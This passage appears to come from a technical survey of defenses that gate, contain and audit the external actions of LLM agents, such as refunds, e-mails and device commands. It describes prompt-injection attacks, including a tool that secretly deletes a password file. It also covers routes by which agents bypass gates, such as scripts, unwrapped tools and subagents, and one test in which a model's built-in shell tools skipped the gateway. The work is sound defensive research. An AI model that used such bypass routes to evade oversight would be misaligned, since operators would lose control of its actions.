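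One attack in the tests uses a tool called validate_patch, which checks a code change as advertised and then silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. A gate on tool calls would not catch this, because the request and the result both look reasonable. AgentBouncer detects the attempted deletion and denies only that. The tool receives a permission error, and the agent can finish its work.

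AgentSentinel, an earlier defense, watches system events and kills the process responsible for a harmful one. In the same attack, it correctly identified the deletion, but only after the file was gone. In 24 of the 340 attacks that Joos and Pradel ran, AgentSentinel killed the process but the full damage still occurred, and in 37 more, part of the damage occurred. These results are close to a direct measurement of late cancellation, although the cancellation came from software rather than a slow operator.

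A coding task triggers about 28,000 checks, so AgentBouncer can't ask a language model about each one. It decides in this order:

1. If the model has already judged the same request during this run, AgentBouncer reuses the answer.
2. Otherwise it consults a fixed list, which permits routine actions such as running system programs.
3. If the model has earlier approved a whole folder or group of addresses that covers the request, AgentBouncer allows it.
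4. Only then does it ask the model whether the action is necessary for the task and safe.

The fixed list settled about 97% of the checks, leaving fewer than eight per task for the model to judge. On tasks without an attack, AgentBouncer raised the average time from 60 to 108 seconds and added $0.0036 in model fees.

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them, from instructions hidden in the task to poisoned code in the repository. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% on an unprotected agent to 10.59% (36 of 340). Most of those 36 were steps that look innocent in isolation, such as reading a configuration file. Without attacks, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. When they removed AgentBouncer's language model and denied everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the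 agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. These percentages aren't comparable with those for Kairos, because the attacks and tasks differ.

AgentBouncer would need changes to work as an approval gate. It checks whether an action is necessary and safe, but a refund that the manager would reject can appear to be both. Reusing answers is also risky when each action needs its own decision. Joos and Pradel identify a request by its operation, its target and, for files, whether the tool reads or writes. The model is also given the body of a web request, but the paper doesn't specify whether a different body makes it a new request. If a different body doesn't, permission for a $40 refund could let through a $400 refund to the same address. A person might also take longer to answer than the tool can wait, as the tests gave each tool four minutes.

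Neither this evaluation nor the one for Kairos includes an operator who cancels a run. Both checks are in a position to stop a refund after cancellation, since even a thread that has outlived its caller needs the kernel or the network to send one. But the monitor would need data showing which run the thread belongs to and that someone has cancelled it, which kernels and proxies don't have unless the agent's runtime supplies it.

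### Stopping a fault that has already spread

Zhan and colleagues address what happens after other agents have already used a faulty result. Their controller, Airlock, works with EdgeCitadel, a runtime that places a privileged program on every host. Agents hold no device credentials. They ask the local program to deliver messages and carry out external actions, and it logs each one. Airlock uses the logs to build a graph of which agent read what, then traces the graph forward from the faulty result to find everything it has reached.

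In the smart-home example, a planner issues a schedule for the devices. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users and remembers earlier exchanges. About a third of the users' requests switch a desk lamp. A separate automation agent operates two other devices and never reads the schedule. The schedule contains a wrong entry, which an alert identifies 15 seconds after the assistant starts work. In the median run without containment, the assistant sends 7 wrong lamp commands before the alert and 13 more after it, starting 7.6 seconds after the alert.

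| Response to the alert | Later wrong lamp commands | Answers based on the bad schedule | Automation agent's commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty output at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source doesn't help here because the assistant has already read the schedule. Cancelling pending commands wouldn't help much either. Zhan and colleagues report a count alongside their workflow benchmarks in which agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable effects when the alert came. The other 75 would come from work that hadn't run yet, so there were no queued commands to cancel.

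In this table, stopping the whole team did as well as full quarantine because the assistant it shut down had no correct answers left to give, with the bad schedule already in its memory. When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, stopping the team lost all 45 correct answers, while blocking the source preserved all 45 and prevented every wrong lamp command. Full quarantine preserved only 9 on average, since its hold usually arrived after the assistant's first read. The best response therefore depends on how far the fault has spread, which an operator can't judge without a record of which agents have read the bad data.

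Airlock's controller can temporarily hold a task, its outgoing actions or a single pending event, or permanently revoke a permission or credential. Full quarantine pauses every affected task and revokes its permission to act externally. The optimized cut searches for the least disruptive set of holds and revocations that separates affected work from the effects the operator wants to protect. In the smart home, it revoked only the assistant's permission to use the lamp. The researchers had classed replies as unprotected, so the assistant kept answering, and most of its answers were wrong. A shop whose agent tells customers about their refunds might want to protect replies too.

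A switch is useful only if it takes effect in time. Airlock relies on one to prevent an effect only if

t + β + L < d

where t is the current time, β allows 50 milliseconds for planning, L is the expected delay in reaching the host (normally 400 milliseconds), and d is the earliest time at which the effect can happen. A lamp command due in 7.6 seconds meets the condition easily. One due in 0.3 seconds doesn't, so Airlock can't count on that switch to stop it. Actual delays can be longer than planned. On the busiest host, the slowest 1% of control commands took 2.3 seconds or more in some tests. When the researchers added a delay of four seconds, a version of Airlock that ignored deadlines let a bad effect through in 1 of 12 runs, and the normal version let none through.

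EdgeCitadel also narrows the gap that SoundGate leaves between a release and the effect. Just before an action, the local program checks it again under the same lock it uses to apply holds, so no hold can take effect between this check and the commit. The program commits the action by writing a log entry before it calls the device, so there can be an instant when a lamp command can no longer be stopped but the lamp is still off.

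Zhan and colleagues also ran the same workflows on other frameworks. With A2A, cancelling the faulty agent prevented all further bad effects in only 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented them in all 42 but saved none of the healthy work at risk. Airlock also prevented them in all 42, and it preserved a median of 83% of that work under full quarantine and 100% under the optimized cut. Returning LangGraph to a checkpoint from before the fault was clean in all 18 runs tested, but it repeated 25 external actions.

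In another trial, agents driven by six sets of language models prepared meeting rooms with real lamps. Neither Airlock setting allowed a wrong protected effect after the alert. The gateway held 704 lamp commands across the 161 runs, and none of these commands switched a lamp, according to the home-automation system's own records.

These results depend on an alert that correctly names the faulty item, which the researchers supplied in the main comparisons. When the alert named only a downstream symptom, the optimized cut was clean in 9 of 12 runs. Airlock also assumes that agents don't try to evade it, and its formal guarantee begins only when every relevant host has confirmed its switches and the controller has read the logs up to that point.

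That took a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests, but it never happened in a stress test with 16 to 63 simulated sites because the controller couldn't read the logs fast enough. At 63 sites, it was typically 50 to 90 seconds behind. Only 1 of 22 runs was free of bad effects after the alert. Airlock correctly reported that it couldn't confirm containment, so an operator would at least know to look for another way to stop the agents.

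### Compensation and effects that nobody can undo

Even when containment works, it does not undo the 7 lamp commands that preceded the alert. Someone can switch a lamp back, and for larger tasks a developer can plan such repairs in advance. Database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for this purpose in 1987. It divides a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it, such as cancelling a hotel booking. SagaLLM applies the idea to plans that several language-model agents carry out.

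Compensation can't retrieve a sent e-mail. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore combine it with holding. Their runtime groups the tool calls that belong together into a transaction, and an adapter for each tool places its effect in one of three main classes:

- **Reversible:** the tool acts at once, and Atomix compensates if the transaction fails. Hotel reservations belong here, even if cancelling costs a fee.
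- **Bufferable:** Atomix stores a change, such as a local file write, and applies it when the transaction commits.
- **Irreversible:** Atomix holds the call until the transaction commits. E-mails and money transfers belong here.

In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then e-mails a confirmation. The reservations go out immediately, but Atomix queues the e-mail and notifies the agent of this. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other two and discards the e-mail.

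Atomix must also establish that no earlier work can still change what a transaction relied on. It gives each transaction T a position in time, e(T), and keeps a marker, frontier(r), for each resource r, such as an order record. A transaction can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change.

Suppose the lamp's refund has position 7 and touches the order record. That record's marker reaches 7 only when every transaction with a lower position that touches the record has committed or aborted, so an unfinished price correction at position 5 would delay the refund.

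If the refund and its announcement belong to one transaction, a refusal can discard both, which a separate check on each tool call doesn't offer. Atomix lets a developer add a final check before the commit, and this check could wait for the manager's answer. In the paper, this check is meant for automatic validation, and a wait of several hours would also hold up later transactions on the same order.

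Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on τ-bench's retail tasks with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without duplicates or leftover changes, practically the same as replaying from a checkpoint, which completed 16. Six other methods, including compensation alone, completed at most 7%. In a test of irreversible sends, which is more relevant here, Atomix blocked all 500 invalid sends and released all 500 valid ones.

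The result holds only for effects that the developer has classified correctly. If an adapter labels the refund tool as reversible, Atomix sends the refund as soon as the model calls the tool. Every call must also go through an adapter, and the prototype runs in a single process. Its protection against duplicates after a crash has passed only unit tests.

Compensation has limits even with correct labels. Other people can see a reversible effect before Atomix undoes it, so a hotel may turn away a guest because of a reservation that lasted two minutes. The attempt to undo the effect may also fail. Compensation can also conflict with the barrier contract. If an operator's cancellation triggers it, the run sends new requests to the hotel and the car company after the operator has asked it to stop. To satisfy the fourth clause, the software would have to finish these requests before confirming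 the operator's cancellation, or the contract would need an exception for them.

Holding effects can still leave a transaction partly complete if two of them are irreversible, because Atomix has to release one first. If the payment service accepts the lamp's refund and the mail service then keeps failing, the customer has the money but no message. Atomix reports this to the operator as a partial commit. It can't guarantee that both effects happen or neither does, because the payment and mail services have no way to commit together.

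## Whether every path to an effect passes the check

Atomix works only on tool calls that go through its adapters, and every other gate described so far depends on a similar condition. SoundGate's proofs cover what happens to a refund after a tool submits it, but they assume that every tool submits its refunds. Khan states explicitly that the guarantees hold if every operation waits for a release before it acts on the outside world.

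It is harder to establish complete mediation, meaning that every path from the agent to an effect passes the gate, than to establish that the gate is correct. The gate is one small program, so a tester can explore its states and compare its outputs with a model. Complete mediation also covers paths that nobody has listed, and a single path that bypasses the gate makes the claim false, no matter how many tests succeed on the known paths.

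*CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes a way to combine security controls for agents, uses a small experiment to separate whether a check works from whether every path to an effect passes it. Its gate lets an effect happen only with a valid permit. When the experiment opens a direct path that needs no permit, the effect happens even though every permit mechanism on the normal path still works correctly. An operator who looked only at the gate's records would find nothing wrong.

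### The routes from one agent to an effect

Suppose the lamp shop's agent has a refund tool, a shell in which it can run commands, and a third-party payment library. A developer has put a wrapper around the refund tool. The agent can still affect the outside world in many ways:

| Route | Example in the shop | Why a check may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped tool | The refund tool asks the gate first | It won't, if the wrapper surrounds the line that sends the request |
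| Forgotten tool | A colleague later adds a tool for store credit | Nobody wrapped it |
| Dynamic dispatch | Code chooses a function by a name that it reads while running | A search of the source code can't tell which function will run |
| Library internals | The payment library retries a request or sends its own receipt | The wrapper handles one call, but the library makes several |
| Script | The agent writes a program and runs it in the shell | A gate on tool calls checks only the command that starts the program |
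| Subagent | A second agent handles complaints on another machine | The first agent's wrappers don't apply there |
| Shared file | A nightly job pays every refund listed in a file | The tool never contacts the payment service |
| Local process | A mail program on the same machine accepts messages | The mail program makes the outside connection |
| Queued remote job | The payment service will pay a refund at midnight | The agent has no part in what happens at midnight |
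| Multi-phase call | The shop reserves money on a card and charges it later | One check may cover only one of the phases |

An agent can take an unguarded route without being malicious. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that decides on a separate machine whether a tool call may proceed. In tests with two agent runtimes, the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools stayed on, and the model used them to carry out the sensitive action, so the request never reached the gateway. Yu similarly concludes from earlier work on permissions that tools with different checks can produce equivalent effects, and that a gate should therefore report which paths it covers.

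*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) organizes its checklist by kind of effect. This is a better starting point for finding these routes than a list of tools, which contains only the tools that someone remembered. The checklist covers files, shell commands, network requests, code repositories, the agent's memory, and software packages and build systems. For most of these, it lists the entry points that should pass the gate and an attempt to bypass the gate that should fail. For instance, alternative network clients must require the same permission as the usual one. These checks are part of the paper's security claim, which doesn't cover any route that a deployment leaves outside the gate.

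The last two routes in the table are a problem even when the first request passes the gate. If the agent schedules a refund for midnight and the operator cancels the run at ten, the gate can refuse every new request, but the payment service already has the instruction, so someone has to cancel the job there. Requiring approval before the agent schedules the job is therefore safer than relying on cancelling the run later.

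In a multi-phase call, one logical action becomes visible outside at more than one point. When a customer buys a replacement lamp, the shop may first reserve the price on the customer's card (an authorization) and take the money when the lamp ships (a capture). Khan recommends giving each phase its own key, as a separate effect, and attaching the approval to the phase that nobody can undo, which is usually the capture. The keys have to differ because SoundGate would refuse the capture as a duplicate of the authorization if both used the order number alone. Separate checks also can't make the phases succeed or fail together. If a manager approves the authorization and later rejects the capture, the reservation stays on the customer's card until someone releases it.

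### From wrappers to kernel rules

Khan tested several ways to secure these routes, most of them features of the Linux kernel.

| Method | Test | Result | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Repair scenarios on six frameworks | The gate controlled the wrapped effects | Any tool that nobody wrapped |
| Static linter | None in Khan's inventory of experiments | None | Dynamic dispatch and library internals |
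| Network namespace | Repair scenarios on five Python frameworks | All passed; an unwrapped tool couldn't connect to the outside | Files, local processes and shared memory |
| eBPF connection hooks | Four kinds of network request | Only requests to the gate succeeded | Files, local processes and shared memory |
| seccomp | Three channels that don't use the network | All three open without it, none with it | Nothing among the three, but it also blocks legitimate file writes |
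| Landlock | Writes to three locations | Only the permitted folder accepted a write | Reading, and any program that acts on files in the permitted folder |

The linter searches source code for calls to effect functions made outside the wrapper. It only checks functions that a developer has registered, so it can catch a careless call to the registered refund function but not a call to a store-credit function that nobody registered. Khan describes it as a best-effort tool that makes accidental bypasses less likely.

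The remaining methods don't depend on reading the code. A network namespace gives a group of processes its own view of the network. Khan started the gate inside one that contained only the loopback interface, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. The repair scenarios for LangGraph, LlamaIndex, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI SDK and CrewAI gave the same results there as before. When an unwrapped tool tried to reach an outside address, the kernel reported that the network was unreachable. Khan expects LangGraph.js to work the same way but did not run it there.

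eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. Khan attached four of them to a group of processes, to check new connections and individually addressed messages under both versions of the internet protocol. On Linux 6.8, the kernel refused every request in the test that wasn't addressed to the gate. This needs no separate network, and Khan recommends it over the namespace where the kernel supports it. Some kernels have a newer interface that may not pass through these hooks, and there the operator should switch that interface off.

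Two conditions made these tests easier than a real deployment. First, a script replaced the model, so nothing inside the namespace needed the internet. A working agent has to contact its model, often from the same process that runs its tools. In that case, the operator must either move the tools into a separate process or allow connections to a second destination. Hempel and colleagues had to make a similar exception for Kairos, which treats the connection to the model provider as internal.

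The second condition is harder to meet because, with SoundGate, the tool itself sends the refund after it receives a release. If the tool can contact only the gate, it can't send even approved refunds to the payment service. Khan's scenarios didn't need a payment service because they recorded effects locally. A shop would need another component outside the restricted area to send approved requests, and would have to trust that component too.

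Khan argues that network rules are enough for the failures measured in the preprint, because e-mails, payments and deployments all leave over the network. The probes mostly wrote log lines, so the argument is about the real actions those lines represent. It holds for a tool that calls a payment service directly, but an e-mail tool may hand its message to a mail program on the same machine, which the rules don't restrict.

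seccomp, which limits the system calls that a process may make, deals with such channels. Khan's stand-in tool tried to write a file, open a connection to a local process and create shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without the seccomp profile, and the kernel refused all three with it. The tool could still submit effects to the gate, through a connection set up in advance. This was a very simple tool, however. The profile blocks all file writes, so a refund tool that saves a draft receipt would stop working.

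Landlock, available since Linux 5.13, can limit a process to writing only in particular folders. In Khan's test, the tool could write to its work folder after the gate had released the write, while the kernel blocked writes to a shared location and to a third location outside any permitted folder. This helps only if the work folder is private. If the shop's nightly job reads refunds from that folder, writing there is itself an effect, and Landlock would allow it without a check by the gate.

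Khan built and tested these kernel controls only on Linux. On other operating systems, a developer would have to rely instead on the wrapper and the linter, or on that system's own confinement features, which Khan has neither implemented nor tested.

### Failing open and failing closed

If the shop relies on wrappers alone, a store-credit tool that nobody wrapped issues credit without a check or a warning. If a rule instead allows connections only to the gate, the tool gets a network error and issues no credit.

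An operator who relies on wrappers has to list every route to an effect and can never be certain the list is complete. If the operator instead denies everything except the gate, any forgotten route is blocked by default. Within the channels the rule covers, this is the most convincing answer to the problem of unlisted paths.

One drawback of the rule is that its warning may come late. Khan writes that a missing wrapper shows up the first time the tool runs, but a tool for recalling dangerous products might first run during an emergency. An engineer who sees only a network error might also try to fix it by allowing the tool to connect anywhere. The developer should therefore run each tool once under the rule before customers depend on it, and the error message should mention the gate.

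A check can also fail after a developer has installed it correctly. CrewAI's hook lets a call proceed if the hook crashes. SoundGate's wrapper blocks the call instead. Khan tested this by submitting effects when the gate had never started and again after killing it, and no effect happened in either case.

Khan also sent the gate 180,000 malformed messages of eight kinds, including random bytes, forged decisions and half-finished lines. None produced a release, and the gate kept running. If an earlier part of its saved log is damaged, the gate won't start until the operator repairs or shortens the log. A shop would have to wait to pay refunds, but the gate wouldn't resume with an incomplete record of which refunds it had already released.

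These results show how the gate responds to faults on the path leading to it. They provide little evidence about a shell command that bypasses the gate. For such a command, only the operating system or the receiving service can fail closed.

### Who can authenticate to the service

The payment service already rejects requests that lack a valid key. If only the gate holds that key, the service will reject any request that bypasses the gate, whether it comes from a forgotten tool, a script or a subagent on another machine. This protection doesn't depend on Linux, and the operator doesn't have to find the routes first, as long as they all end at a service that checks the key.

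In practice, agents can often get keys easily. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security architecture for agents in healthcare, reports that an audit of a fleet of agents found credentials in shell start-up files, configuration files that any user on the machine could read, and files in the agents' workspaces. The architecture moves all of these credentials into a proxy that runs beside each agent. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. Someone who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy but can't copy the key.

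An agent may be able to cause harm just by using the proxy. The paper's proxy limits the number of requests, their destinations and their size. An unapproved refund could meet all of these limits, and the proxy would then attach a valid key to it. Keeping the key in a separate component enforces approval only if that component also requires approval before using the key.

By default, Kodathala's gateway only returns a verdict, and the agent's runtime carries out the call. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards permitted calls itself and looks up the key only after authorizing them. This mode would also let the approved refund leave a restricted network. Zhan and colleagues use a similar arrangement for device credentials in EdgeCitadel.

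Copies of the old key may survive in a backup or a forgotten configuration file, so the shop should issue a new key to the gate and cancel the old one. The shop also has to look for other ways the agent could authenticate, such as a browser in which an employee is still logged in to the payment service. Keeping keys in the gate gives no protection where an internal service accepts any request from the company's own network, as some do, or for effects such as writing to a shared file.

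### How papers claim complete mediation

Researchers often claim that their design provides complete mediation, but their evaluation tests something else. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) presents ARM, a monitor between an agent and its tool servers. Chinaei argues that ARM achieves complete mediation because it is the only MCP proxy between the two, so "there is no alternative path" under the assumed deployment.

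That describes how someone should install ARM. The three attack scenarios in the evaluation compare two ways of tracking where data came from, and none tests a route around ARM. Chinaei's list of dangerous tools includes one that runs code. ARM would check the call that starts a program, but a network request from that program wouldn't be an MCP call. An operator who offers such a tool therefore needs another control on what the program can reach.

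*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) states the assumption more explicitly. Agenra is a policy language for agents' permissions, and its checking core comes with proofs written in Lean, a language for mathematical proof. The proofs assume that all relevant messages, writes and delegated tasks pass through a point represented in the policy. They also assume that tools have only the effects that the application declares for them, and that nobody tampers with the code that dispatches calls. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their boundary inside Python doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. In the shop, the payment library would run on the trusted side of that boundary, so the proofs wouldn't cover a receipt that the library sends automatically.

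Hempel and colleagues criticize monitors of this kind for covering only the interface that the agent declares, which makes complete mediation an assumption about the deployment. Kairos also depends on an assumption, that its file, network and control channels are the only exits from the virtual machine. This assumption is easier to check because a virtual machine has few channels and they change only when someone reconfigures it, whereas a company's list of tools can change every week. The channels also stay the same when the agent writes a script that nobody foresaw.

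Zhan and colleagues claim that EdgeCitadel provides complete mediation over registered messages and device actions, so the claim does not cover unregistered actions.

*Governed MCP* (2026) contains the most informative claim, because it gives a count and a correction. The project enforces rules for agents' tools inside an operating system's kernel. An earlier version of the paper claimed that 123 paths existed and that the system mediated all of them. The author then built a test that runs inside the system and lists every path by which an agent can directly reach it. The test found 59 paths:

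- 43 passed through a check.
- 10 needed no check, because they only read data or reached no protected resource.
- 6 reached a resource without any check. They include operations that store data and send messages.

The author withdrew the claim of full coverage. About 88% of the 49 paths that needed a check had one. That percentage doesn't measure safety, since a single unchecked way to send messages may be enough to cause harm. The count also covers only synchronous paths, where the agent waits for the result, so it could miss jobs that run later. Even so, an operator can act on a list of six known gaps, but not on a general assurance that every call goes through a proxy.

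### How Linux developers checked their hooks

Operating-system researchers have worked on the same problem. The Linux Security Modules framework adds hooks to the Linux kernel, which are points where a security module can refuse an operation. In *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) looked for operations that the hooks had missed.

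They also explain why the hooks were inside the kernel. Every sensitive operation that a program requests must pass through the system-call interface, so a check there can easily cover all of them. But another program may replace a file between the check and its use, so that the kernel acts on something nobody authorized. A hook next to the operation avoids this problem, but almost any kernel function might touch sensitive data, and a reviewer has no single place to confirm that all the hooks are present.

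An agent's developer faces a similar choice about where to put the check. A kernel rule around the whole process covers scripts and libraries, but at that level a refund appears only as a connection to an address. A wrapper around the refund call has access to the order number and the amount, but it covers only the calls where a developer added it. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer checks at the system-call boundary and gives its model the task and the tool call as context, which recovers some of the information missing at that level.

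Edwards and colleagues had no complete list of the checks that each operation needed. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place and looked for exceptions:

1. They modified the kernel to record system calls, hook checks and accesses to sensitive data.
2. They ran programs on it and grouped the accesses by the checks that had preceded them.
3. They looked for inconsistencies. The same access, within the same system call and with the same inputs, should have had the same checks whichever path the kernel took through its code.
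4. They examined the exceptions by hand.

On Linux 2.4.16, this method found three errors in the placement of file-system hooks, which developers then fixed, and another anomaly that led to considerable discussion. People who understood the kernel well had placed those hooks, so a team shouldn't expect the wrappers in its own code to be placed more accurately.

The method can find only exceptions. It would flag two refunds that had no release from the gate if 400 others had one. But if nobody wrapped the store-credit tool, none of the credits has a release, so there is no inconsistency to find. *ACMiner* (2019), a study of permission checks in Android, describes the lack of a reliable standard as a general difficulty in the field and notes that earlier studies commonly looked for inconsistencies instead.

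A second method, static analysis, examines source code without running it. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) applied an existing analysis tool to the same hooks. According to Edwards and colleagues, static analysis can cover every path through code that follows the language's type rules, but it is more complex than run-time analysis and tends to raise more false alarms. Run-time analysis covers only the code and inputs that the test programs use. *Runtime Verification of Linux Kernel Security Module* (2020) describes another static approach, in which a compiler plug-in extracts each function's possible paths while the kernel is built, and the analysis searches for any without a hook.

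Static analysis covers only code that exists when the analysis is done. The kernel's source code meets that condition, but an agent may write a script after the analysis has finished. Static analysis is still useful for the tools that developers write, but the agent's scripts need a control that operates while they run.

### Evidence that a deployer can gather

A shop can test its own coverage in two ways, and each finds gaps that the other misses.

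The first is to make calls outside the wrapper, in a test environment with a test account at the payment service. The developer tries a harmless effect from each place where the agent can run code, including the tool process, the shell and any subagent. The operating system or the service should block each attempt. The developer also needs to confirm that the same attempt succeeds when the protection is off, because a mistyped address would fail too. Khan's Landlock test includes a check of this kind. It first confirms that the kernel refuses a forbidden write, so a machine without working Landlock can't appear to pass.

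New tools and upgrades can open new routes, so the shop should repeat these test calls after every change. The calls can cover a route that the agent almost never uses, but only if someone has thought of that route. Kodathala supplies a conformance checker to help close the gap left by built-in tools.

The second way is to compare the payment service's records with the gate's log. This can reveal a route nobody thought of, as long as the agent has used it.

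| Payment service | Gate's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One refund | A release shortly before | The refund took the intended route |
| One refund | No release | Something went around the gate, or an employee paid by hand |
| One refund | A release shortly after | The wrapper is in the wrong place, or the two clocks disagree |
| Two refunds | One release | The tool or its library repeated the request |
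| No refund | A release | The tool crashed, or the service rejected the request |

Two preparations make the comparison much more reliable. If the agent has its own key at the payment service, the shop can separate the agent's refunds from those employees make. If the tool also sends the service the gate's name for the effect, the shop can match entries exactly instead of by time and amount.

If a comparison finds a matching release for every one of 3,000 refunds, the true share of refunds that bypass the gate is probably below 1 in 1,000, assuming later work resembles the sample. A new tool or an attacker looking for an unusual route would break that assumption. The comparison also happens after the money has moved, so it can reveal a gap but can't prevent the first loss.

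Hosted agent platforms, where a vendor runs the agent on its own machines, don't allow most of this. Khan excluded closed platforms from the measurements because they offer no local runtime to instrument. A customer can't make a test call from inside the vendor's process or apply a kernel rule to it, but can still compare its own payment account records with whatever approval log the vendor provides. If the platform lets tools call an outside address, the customer can also keep the payment key in its own gateway, so that a refund has to pass a check the customer controls. Only the vendor can test whether the platform's other built-in tools go through its checks.
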